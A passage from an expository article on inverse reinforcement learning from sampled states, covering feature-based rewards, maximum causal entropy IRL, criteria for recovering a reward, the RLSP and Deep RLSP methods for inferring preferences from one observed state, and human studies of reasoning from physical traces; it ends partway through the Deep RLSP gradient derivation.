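# Inverse reinforcement learning from sampled states: which states, how many, and from which policy

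## Rewards, policies and sampled states

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. A reward function represents that goal by giving each situation a score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first formal statement of the problem, with the first algorithms, in 2000. Engineers have since used the approach to teach a remote-controlled helicopter difficult manoeuvres and to predict taxi routes, two applications that Arora and Doshi describe in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

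Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because people can often do a task well without being able to write down a reward function for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A driver trades off speed, distance to other cars, distance to the kerb and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng can both drive, but neither is confident of being able to specify the weights for these factors.

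The algorithm that infers the reward, called the learner, usually has recordings of the whole behaviour. Sometimes it has only a few states that the behaviour passed through or left behind, such as a room as its owner left it that morning. How much it can then infer depends on which states it has, how many, and which policy produced them.

### The vase and the purple door

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to reach a purple door in a room with a breakable vase in the middle. The robot's owner, Alice, has been moving about the room for some time. The standard mathematical model of such a situation is a Markov decision process.

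A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is intact. An action is something the robot can do, such as stepping left or staying put. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, a step onto the vase breaks it, and a step on a slippery floor might fail one time in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the history. A policy fixes the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The policy's state distribution is how often it visits each state.

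The reward $r(s)$ is the score for being in state $s$. Many authors let it depend on the action and the next state as well. The horizon $T$ is the last time step that counts, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. The return of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted total,

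$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r(s_t)\right],$$

and an optimal policy is one that makes this as large as possible.

In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown. The learner knows the states and actions, usually knows the dynamics, and has some evidence of how Alice behaved. It must find a reward that explains this evidence, which requires an assumption about how a reward turns into a policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption a behavioural model. Even with a behavioural model, the answer is rarely unique. If the model is that Alice behaves optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything she does, because every policy is then optimal. Less trivial rewards can also fit her behaviour equally well, including any that differ only by shaping. Shaping is a change to the reward,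 built from a function of the state, that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

### Rewards built from features

Most of the methods for small numbers of states assume that the reward is linear in features:

$$r(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of measurable facts about the state, called features, and $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The designer chooses the features, and the learner has to find the weights.

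In a simple example, one feature equals 1 when the robot is at the purple door and another equals 1 when the vase is broken, with true weights of 1 and −2. Each run has six states and no discounting. A robot that walks straight through the vase breaks it in the second state and reaches the door in the third. It spends four states at the door and five with the vase broken, for a return of 4 − 10 = −6. A robot that goes around the vase reaches the door in the fifth state, for a return of 2. If the designer forgets the vase and sets its weight to zero, the returns become 4 and 2, so the robot walks through the vase.

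The calculation used only how often each feature occurred on each path, and the same is true in general. Let $\mu(\pi)$, the feature counts of policy $\pi$, be the expected discounted sum of the features under $\pi$. Then $G(\pi) = \theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so, as Abbeel and Ng point out, any policy with the same feature counts as the demonstrator earns the same return, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the features. If it isn't, the imitator can do worse than the demonstrator, by an amount that grows with the largest error in any one state's reward when the features are used to approximate it.

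### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

People are seldom exactly optimal, and a learner that assumed they were would have to discard a correct reward after one clumsy step. The usual remedy is to assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Brian Ziebart and colleagues built this into maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2010, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact derivation. The demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for randomness in the choice of action. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

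$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

$P$ is the dynamics, $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in $s$ at time $t$. At the horizon, $Q_T(s,a)$ is just the reward, and an algorithm computes the earlier values by working backwards from there. The demonstrator picks the better of two actions about 52% of the time when their values differ by 0.1, and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Multiplying every weight in $\theta$ by ten therefore describes a demonstrator who has the same priorities but chooses the better action much more reliably.

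The equations are "soft" because they replace the ordinary maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Two actions worth 1 each give a state the value $1 + \ln 2$, or about 1.69, where the ordinary maximum would give 1, so a state is worth more when it offers several good actions. Shah and colleagues call this demonstrator Boltzmann-rational, whereas Skalse and Abate reserve the term for a demonstrator who applies the same exponential rule to ordinary optimal values. A demonstrator using the soft values may choose a suboptimal action more often than the optimal one, which cannot happen with the ordinary values.

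"Causal" means that the entropy bonus at each step depends only on what the agent knows by then. An earlier method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, scores whole trajectories by the exponential of their return, which fails when outcomes are uncertain. Gleave and Toyer describe a short cut that leads with equal probability to a goal worth 1 or a state worth −100, next to a longer path that always reaches the goal. The earlier model treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a fixed penalty of $\ln 2$. If the discount is steep enough, it predicts that the agent will take the short cut.

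### How the learner adjusts the weights

The learner looks for the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrator's behaviour most probable. Writing $L(\theta)$ for the log-likelihood, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

This formula is the demonstrator's feature counts minus those of the policy that the current reward implies. Suppose Alice never breaks the vase, but under the policy for the current weights the vase is broken for an average of 1.2 time steps per run. The entry for that feature is 0 − 1.2, so the learner lowers the weight on broken vases, solves the soft Bellman equations again and repeats the comparison until the two sets of counts agree. The formula is exact for the demonstrator's true distribution. With a finite set of demonstrations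 it is approximate, because the sampled transitions will not follow the dynamics perfectly.

One half of the gradient requires data about the demonstrator, Alice, and the other requires the dynamics or a simulator. When the reward depends only on states, Alice's half can be computed without her actions. If there is also no discounting, the order of her states isn't needed either, because her feature counts equal the number of states in a run times the average features of a state drawn uniformly at random from that run. A sampled state is a single state drawn from the demonstrator's behaviour, without the actions or states around it. Sampled states can therefore carry much of the information in a full recording.

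### From a known policy to a single state

Evidence about a demonstrator comes in grades, which the table lists from richest to poorest.

| Evidence | What the learner has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Known policy | Alice's probability of each action in every state, even in states she never enters | Only the reward itself |
| Full trajectories | Her states and actions, in order, for some number of runs | Her choices in states she did not visit |
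| State sequences | The same runs without the actions | The action, wherever two actions could have led to the same next state |
| Unordered states | A pile of undated photographs of the room | Which state followed which |
| One state | One photograph | Any idea of frequency, and everything that came before |

The ranking compares equal amounts of data, and a thousand unordered states may well be more informative than one short trajectory. Skalse and Abate work with a known policy, which stands in for unlimited data. Arora and Doshi define the problem for either a policy or a set of trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng use state sequences as demonstrations. Shah and colleagues use only one state. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) also reproduced skills in the MuJoCo physics simulator from a single state sampled from the optimal policy for each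 skill.

A single state can be evidence of a person's preferences. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon and colleagues describe a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, and a robot can infer that it should too. The room in Shah and colleagues also has carpets, but walking on them leaves no mark, so the final state looks much the same whether or not Alice likes carpets, and the learner can infer little about that preference. An intact vase is informative because many of the ways of crossing the room would have broken it.

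### Three policies behind one set of states

Inferring a reward from states requires at least one policy besides the one the robot will eventually follow. "Reference policy" is a general term for any such policy, and it covers three roles. The demonstrator is the person or trained policy whose behaviour the learner uses as evidence about the reward. The sampling policy determines which states enter the data. The baseline policy is the default behaviour with which the learner compares the demonstrator's choices.

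One policy often fills two of the roles. If Alice wears a camera, she is both the demonstrator and the sampling policy. But suppose a robot wanders around her house at random, stops now and then, and asks Alice which way she would go from there, and the learner scores her answers by how much better they turn out than standing still. Alice is now the demonstrator, the random walk is the sampling policy, and standing still is the baseline policy. A learner that confused the first two would treat the states the robot visited as states Alice chose to visit. If the robot had spent an hour stuck in a cupboard, the learner would wrongly infer that Alice likes being there.

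The literature has no standard terms for these roles. Arora and Doshi call the demonstrator the "expert". In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call the policy that gathers their data the "sampler". Gleave and Toyer explain guided cost learning, in which a "proposal distribution" supplies trajectories for the second half of the gradient. In practice, this distribution mixes a trained policy with an approximation of the expert. Shah and colleagues describe a rival method that penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing, and they use "baseline policy" for an agent that takes only no-op actions. They also use "baselines" for the methods they compare theirs with. Their "initial state" is the state in which the robot starts, which is the last state of Alice's trajectory.

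### What counts as recovering a reward

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the claim that a learner recovered the reward means little without a stated standard for recovery. The weakest of the three common standards, same behaviour, requires the learned and true rewards to have the same optimal policies under the original dynamics. A stricter standard, same ranking, requires both rewards to put all policies in the same order, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate note that the same ranking implies the same optimal policies, but not the reverse.

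The remaining standard is good behaviour under new dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by a worst case. For each set of dynamics $P$ in some collection, they take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward $\hat r$ and ask how far it falls short of the best possible value under the true reward $r$:

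$$\max_{P}\; \big[\, V_P^{*}(r) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r) \,\big].$$

In their setting, these values include the entropy bonus. A reward can meet the ranking standard in one environment without meeting this standard, because two rewards can agree on every policy in Alice's house but disagree in a house where doors open differently.

A small example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how the standards differ. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learner infers the ranking A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and behaves perfectly, even though the learned ranking is wrong. Once A is unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

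Subtracting one reward from the other can't replace these standards, because two rewards can be almost identical numerically and still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate give the example of a reward multiplied by a tiny positive number and the same reward multiplied by the matching negative number. The common practice has been to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true one. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe and colleagues call this process indirect, and Gleave and colleagues explain how it can mislead in both directions. A good reward fails the test if the training algorithm optimises it poorly, and a bad reward can pass, as the ordering A, C, B does, if the test environment never requires a choice between B and C.

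A high return is even weaker evidence for a learned reward when the policy that earns it was trained while the reward was being learned. McKinney and colleagues tested this with rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectory segments rather than from demonstrations. They froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they trained the original policy for between one and eight million steps while learning the reward. More training raised that policy's true return but lowered the return of the new policies. They suspect that the better-trained policy filled the data with high-reward behaviour, which made the learned reward a poor guide for an untrained policy. They found no significant effect of this kind in their small tabular environments. They also cite an inverse reinforcement learning method by Ni and colleagues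 whose retrained policies matched the expert, so the failure is not inevitable when the reward is learned from demonstrations.

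## Inferring a reward from one observed state

Suppose Alice's robot first sees a room on the day it starts work, and a vase has stood unbroken in the middle of the floor for some time. Shah and colleagues argue that the robot can learn something about what Alice wants from this state. They assume that people have been acting in the room and that their actions at least roughly followed their preferences. The room is then in a state that people with those preferences tend to produce, so a learner can look for preferences that would have produced it.

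The first premise matters because some features of a room have nothing to do with anyone's wishes. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) contrasts a vase that stays intact with a vase that gathers dust. Keeping a vase intact takes effort from people who walk past it, and few reward functions would motivate that effort. Dust settles under almost any reward function, so a dusty vase is little evidence of what Alice wants. The learner can only draw this distinction if it knows the dynamics. If it assumed that vases stay clean by themselves, it might infer that Alice had deliberately made hers dusty.

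Under the second premise, the absence of damage is evidence of what Alice wants. An intact vase suggests that she wants it intact, because she would have broken it if she had wanted it broken, and would probably have knocked it over at some point if she had been indifferent. The state can also suggest things to do. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked, because someone must have put them in the basket. But the state provides no such evidence about preferences that nobody acted on, such as wanting the atmosphere to contain oxygen.

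The argument also explains the common intuition that a robot in doubt should do nothing. If people have already arranged a place to suit themselves, most changes will make it worse. Penalising the robot for every change it makes would build in that intuition, but it would also discourage changes that people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a robot with such a penalty, when asked for coffee, might buy a cup to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker. A robot that had inferred Alice's preferences could tell which changes she would welcome.

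### How much an intact vase is worth

Suppose Alice passes $n$ vases and has one chance to break each. If breaking a vase costs her $c$ units of reward, a Boltzmann-rational Alice leaves it intact with probability $1/(1+e^{-c})$. This is 0.5 if she is indifferent and 0.881 if the cost is 2. When the robot finds all $n$ vases intact, the evidence favours a cost of 2 over indifference by

$$\left(\frac{0.881}{0.5}\right)^n.$$

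For one vase the ratio is 1.76 to 1, and for five it is about 17 to 1. A robot that initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would be 64% confident that Alice cares after seeing one intact vase, and 94% confident after five. If one of the five were broken, the ratio would fall to about 2.3 to 1. For $n = 0$ the ratio is exactly 1, so a room full of vases that Alice never went near is no evidence of whether she cares about them.

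A single vase can favour any hypothesis over indifference by at most 2 to 1, because an indifferent Alice leaves it intact half the time. The likelihood keeps rising as $c$ grows, so a learner that only maximised the likelihood would conclude that Alice's aversion to broken vases was infinite. A prior over the weights prevents this, and Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian. With a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimate of $c$ is about 0.40 after one intact vase and 1.18 after five.

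### Summing over every possible past

In the vase example, the number of chances Alice had is part of the story. A real learner sees only the final state and has to consider every route that could have led there. Shah and colleagues call their algorithm for this Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It counts time backwards from the robot's arrival at time 0, so Alice starts in state $s_{-T}$ and the robot observes $s_0$. The probability of one complete past $\tau$ is

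$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational Alice with reward weights $\theta$. The probability of the observed state is the sum over all the pasts that end in it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

RLSP climbs the gradient of the logarithm of this sum. The gradient of each $p(\tau \mid \theta)$ is $p(\tau \mid \theta)$ times the gradient of its own logarithm, and dividing $p(\tau \mid \theta)$ by $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ gives the probability of that past given the observed state. Therefore

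$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

In effect, the learner treats each possible past as a demonstration, computes how it would change the weights, and averages these changes, counting each in proportion to the probability of its past. These probabilities depend on the current $\theta$, so the learner's estimate of what Alice did changes with its estimate of what she wants.

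The gradient for one past is a sum over its time steps of

$$g_t(s_t,a_t) = \phi(s_t) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\, F_{t+1}(s') - F_t(s_t).$$

Here $F_t(s)$ is the expected total of each feature between time $t$ and time 0, given that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$. So $g_t$ is the change in the expected features once she has picked her action. For example, if there is one vase, Alice can break it only on her last step, and the current weight on broken vases is zero, then the expected number of broken vases before she chooses is 0.5. After she chooses to walk around the vase it is 0, so $g_t$ is −0.5 and the learner lowers the weight. At a weight of −2, the same choice gives only −0.119, because the model already made her likely to avoid the vase.

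This gradient uses the outcomes Alice could expect from her action, whereas the usual approximation uses the state that happened to follow. Good and bad luck average out over many demonstrations but not in a single observed state, so Shah and colleagues derived the exact form.

Listing every possible past is impractical even in a small world, because five actions and twenty steps give about 95 trillion action sequences. RLSP instead computes the sum over all pasts by dynamic programming, which reuses the same calculation for all pasts that pass through the same state at the same time.

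1. Solve the soft Bellman equations backwards from time 0 to get Alice's policy $\pi_t$.
2. Work backwards again to get $F_t$, starting from $F_0(s) = \phi(s)$.
3. Work forwards from $-T$ to get $p_t(s)$, the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$.
4. During the same forward pass, keep a running total $G_t(s)$ of the gradients of all the pasts that reach $s$ by time $t$, each multiplied by its probability. The total starts at zero and follows
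$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big[\, p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s) \,\big].$$
5. Divide $G_0(s_0)$ by $p_0(s_0)$ to get the gradient, add the gradient of the log prior, adjust $\theta$ and start again.

The computation now grows linearly with $T$ instead of exponentially. It still requires a table with an entry for every state, so Lindner and colleagues later replaced the table with learned models that simulate backwards from $s_0$.

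RLSP returns a single best estimate of the weights. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole distribution of plausible rewards, but it was slower and noisier, and they did not pursue it. With only a single estimate, the robot can't tell why the weight on broken vases is near zero. Alice may have had many chances to break one and behaved as if she didn't care, or she may have had no chances, so the weight stayed near its prior value. The full distribution would be narrow in the first case and wide in the second, so the robot could ask Alice about the features it was unsure of.

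### Tests in five gridworlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid-shaped environments. In each one, the designer gives the robot a specified reward $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ that leaves out something Alice cares about. RLSP infers $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ from the state in which the robot starts, and the robot then plans with the sum

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

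Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others. The first follows only the specified reward. The second is also penalised whenever the features differ from their values in $s_0$. The third uses relative reachability, which penalises the robot for making states harder to reach. They tuned the trade-off $\lambda$ for every method. The table gives the results when the learner knows where Alice started.

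| Does the robot behave as Alice wants? | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple collection | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, easy version | Yes | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Yes |
| Batteries, hard version | No | No | No | Yes |
| Far-away vase | No | Yes | Yes | No |

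The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty steps on it immediately, because a broken train stays where it was in $s_0$. RLSP puts a negative weight on breaking the train and no weight on its position, which changes constantly regardless of what Alice wants.

In the apple world, the specified reward is zero everywhere. Alice started with an empty basket, and the robot finds two apples in it. From this, RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, and the robot picks more. The two penalties can only discourage changes, so neither could lead the robot to pick an apple.

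In the battery world, a train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two spare batteries, and now there is one and the train is still running. Both penalties count using up the last battery as damage. In the hard version, where the specified reward depends only on the purple door, the robots using these penalties let the train stop. The RLSP robot delivers the battery. It also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because in this world someone who wanted to get rid of batteries would act almost the same as someone who wanted to keep the train running.

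The results show that one state can contain enough information to separate wanted from unwanted side effects, at least in worlds that Shah and colleagues designed for the purpose. They gave RLSP the exact dynamics and a hand-written list of features. The list already included "number of broken vases", so the learner only had to find the sign and size of that feature's weight. Relative reachability also needs the dynamics, but it doesn't need a list of features.

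### Where Alice started

RLSP fails in the last world because Alice started in the bottom left corner, and every sensible route from there to her goal kept well away from the vase. This is close to the case of $n = 0$. RLSP gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot, whose route runs through the vase, breaks it.

The robot spares the vase when the learner does not know where Alice started and considers every starting state equally likely. If she had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase. The learner therefore considers some pasts in which she went out of her way to avoid breaking it.

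The same uncertainty weakens the inference in the original room, where Alice did have to avoid the vase. Suppose the learner assigns a 50% chance to her having passed one vase and a 50% chance to her having passed none. The vase survives with probability 0.75 if she is indifferent and 0.94 if breaking it lowers her reward by 2, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. The ratio would be 1.76 to 1 if the learner assigned a 100% chance to her having passed the vase, and 1 to 1 if it assigned a 0% chance. Shah and colleagues likewise found that, with the uniform prior, RLSP put a smaller penalty on broken vases in the original room, though still enough to protect the vase.

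They also found that uncertainty about the starting state corrected an error in the inferred reward. With a known start, only a few routes fit the evidence in the original room, and most of them cross a carpet, so RLSP wrongly infers that Alice slightly likes carpets. With a uniform prior, many routes that avoid the carpets also fit, and the inferred weight on carpets drops to nearly zero. Shah and colleagues conclude that the prior over starting states does not need to be chosen with particular care.

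The far-away vase supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because Alice never had a real chance to break it. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the learner would have drawn the same inference in either case. The inference happens to be right because Shah and colleagues gave Alice a dislike of broken vases. Here, not knowing the starting state biases the learner towards caution without providing information about Alice. That bias may well be good for a household robot.

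### How long she has been there

The learner also has to assume a value for $T$, the number of steps Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed value while using the uniform prior over starting states. With a known start, a wrong $T$ often made the start and the final state incompatible.

Performance fell when the assumed $T$ was too short, because one or two actions could serve almost any goal, leaving the learner unsure what Alice wants. When $T$ was too long, the effect depended on the kind of preference. The learner could still infer what to avoid, because a vase that has survived a hundred steps is better evidence of care than one that has survived ten. But it got worse at inferring what to do. Two apples in a hundred steps suggest that Alice hardly wants apples, since she could have picked many more. In the battery world, the only history that fits a hundred steps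 has Alice waiting until the 98th to replace the battery, which makes little sense under any reward.

In these tests, a robot with a badly wrong $T$ did about as well as it would have done with the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to people, who make long plans with many stages. In the equations, Alice's plans also end when the robot arrives. A robot that arrived while she was baking would find flour and eggs on the worktop and might infer that she likes to keep them there.

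### When the inferred reward opposes the task

RLSP looks for rewards under which Alice would have ended up in $s_0$, so the reward it finds is likely to be very high in $s_0$. A robot that followed this reward alone would usually do nothing, but Alice gives the robot a task because she wants something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if her room is a mess, the inferred reward will not favour tidying it, even though she has just asked the robot to do so.

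Adding the two rewards resolves the conflict between them only through the choice of $\lambda$. Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior on the specified reward, so that the observed state modifies that reward directly. This assumes that Alice's past behaviour probably served the reward she has now specified, even though she made the request because the room isn't yet as she wants it. The two methods performed about equally well, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust.

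A better solution might be to split the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing, such as reaching the black door, and the conditions she respected on the way, such as leaving vases intact. The robot would keep the conditions and drop the task. One state from one person gives little basis for the split. Shah and colleagues suggest looking at several people with different errands, since they would mostly share the same conditions. Without a split, the robot may pursue an inferred task instead of the one it received. For example, the apple-picking robot does what Alice used to do, which may not be what she wants now.

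The conflict is milder when the task is to continue something the user has begun. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark in which a robot puts new objects away in a partly arranged home. The existing arrangement is evidence of how the user would want the job done, so the robot has no reason to choose between the arrangement and the job. The robot also has earlier observations of the user arranging objects, which give it more evidence than a single state would.

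### The state as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers another way to read the observed state. Alice has, in effect, chosen it from the set of all the states she could have left behind. To score a state $s$, the learner takes the average reward of all the pasts that end in $s$, counting each past equally, and makes the probability of the choice proportional to the exponential of that average:

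$$p(s \mid r) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{Unif}(\text{pasts ending in } s)}\big[r(\tau)\big]\Big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably Alice chooses well. RLSP computes the probability of each past and then adds the probabilities, whereas the learner here averages first and then applies the exponential. Jeon and colleagues describe the result as almost the same as RLSP, and note that the two would be equivalent only if a linear rule replaced the exponential.

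The two models can differ greatly when Alice has had many chances to break the vase. Suppose she crosses the room five times, each time going either through the vase's spot or around it. Only one of the 32 possible sequences of routes leaves the vase intact, so under RLSP's model an indifferent Alice leaves it intact with probability 1/32. If ending up with a broken vase lowers her reward by 2, the probability rises to about 0.19. An intact vase therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by about 6 to 1. The choice model has just two options, intact and broken. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of intact is 0.5 if Alice is indifferent and 0.881 if she cares. The ratio is 1.76 to 1 however often she crossed the room, so the choice model leaves out the extra evidence from repeated chances.

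The choice model has the advantage that the same formula covers demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and switching the robot off. If these signals are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply their probabilities. The model's weakness is that the learner has to guess which options the person had. If the learner includes a state with a broken vase, and Alice could hardly have reached that state, it may conclude that she chose to leave the vase intact.

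### How people reason from crumbs

People seem to make similar inferences without training. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 adults pictures of rooms on a seven-by-seven grid. Each room had up to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants rated how likely the person who dropped the crumbs was to have come through each door and to be heading for each goal.

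The researchers compared these ratings with a model that, like RLSP, sums over possible pasts:

$$p(d, g \mid s) \propto p(d,g) \sum_{\tau} p(s \mid \tau)\, p(\tau \mid d, g).$$

Here $d$ is the door, $g$ the goal and $s$ the scene. The person usually takes an efficient path and drops the crumbs at a random point along it, so $p(s \mid \tau)$ is one divided by the path's length if the path crosses the crumbs, and zero otherwise. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at $r = 0.94$. The correlation was only 0.49 for a regression on surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, even though the researchers had trained it on participants' judgements. In another experiment, 160 people also saw which doors or goals the person had used on nine earlier visits, and the correlation was 0.91 for the model that used this information.

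Another 40 participants drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals of these paths correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment, which supports the idea that people reconstruct the behaviour and infer the goal from it. The fit was weaker ($r = 0.76$, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91) when participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been in the room.

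These correlations measure how closely people agree with the model, not how often they are right. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues scored accuracy directly by asking 90 participants which of two people in a house had fetched a snack or watched television. Participants judged from what was left behind, from a sound recording or from both. On a scale where 50 means complete uncertainty and 100 means confidently right, they averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both. Some scenes were ambiguous by design, so a perfect score was impossible, but people are often quite unsure who acted when they have one set of traces.

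Children can use evidence that something happened, such as the crumbs, and evidence that something did not, such as the intact vase. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that when children see no trace of an action, they consider how hard it would have been to hide one.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues told their participants that someone had been in the room and had gone straight to a goal, and asked where the person was going. That is a much narrower question than how much the person minds breaking things. Outside the laboratory, an observer must first decide whether a person was involved. In a review of this research, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that people associate order with an agent's presence from infancy onwards. This association can disappear or reverse when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order.

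## Simulating backwards when the states cannot be enumerated

RLSP uses a table of states, which is feasible in a gridworld but not for a simulated robot, whose state is a list of continuous joint angles and velocities. The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot in the MuJoCo simulator, has 17 of these numbers. Dividing each into ten ranges would give $10^{17}$ states. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues introduced Deep RLSP, which replaces the sum over all possible pasts with a sample of likely ones.

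The simplest way to sample the past is to simulate Alice from a plausible start and keep the runs that end in the observed state $s_0$, but almost none do. Lopez-Brau and colleagues sampled pasts this way for their cookie-crumb model, and Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* that this took over 300,000 runs per goal on a seven-by-seven grid. In a continuous space, a forward run will practically never hit $s_0$ exactly. Deep RLSP simulates backwards from $s_0$, so every run ends in that state.

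### Running the past in reverse

Backward sampling relies on the Markov property. Once the learner knows $s_{t+1}$, later states and actions provide no further information about what came before it. The probability of a past given the observed state therefore splits into single steps:

$$p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, \theta)\; p(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta).$$

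The first factor is the inverse policy, which gives the probability of each action Alice might have taken to arrive in $s_{t+1}$. The second is the inverse dynamics model, which gives the probability of each state she might have taken that action in. The learner draws Alice's last action, then the state before it, then the action before that, and so on. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "inverse dynamics" usually means a model that infers the action from the states on either side of it.)

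Both factors follow from Bayes' rule:

$$p(s_t, a_t \mid s_{t+1}) = \frac{p_t(s_t)\, \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_{t+1}(s_{t+1})}.$$

Suppose Alice is in the hall. Before taking that into account, the probability that she was in the kitchen, to the west, one step ago is 0.6, and the probability that she was in the study, to the east, is 0.2. From either room she walks into the hall half the time, and she could not have reached it from anywhere else, so the inverse policy assigns 75% to a step east and 25% to a step west. Given a step east, the inverse dynamics model assigns probability 1 to the kitchen as her previous location.

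The 75% depends on where Alice tends to be, which depends on what she wants, so each change to $\theta$ makes the inverse policy out of date. The inverse dynamics can depend on $\theta$ too. A vase that is broken now may already have been broken a step ago or may have just fallen, and the odds depend on how careful Alice is. This matters less in MuJoCo, whose dynamics Lindner and colleagues describe as almost deterministic in both directions. They retrain the inverse policy after every update to $\theta$ but train the inverse dynamics model only once.

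### Backward counts minus forward counts

For each sampled past, the learner calculates nearly the same gradient as it would for a real demonstration. It simulates backwards from $s_0$ to some earlier state $s_{-T}$, then simulates the current policy forwards from $s_{-T}$ for the same number of steps, and subtracts the second set of feature counts from the first:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward from } s_0}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward from } s_{-T}}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s'_t)\right]\right].$$

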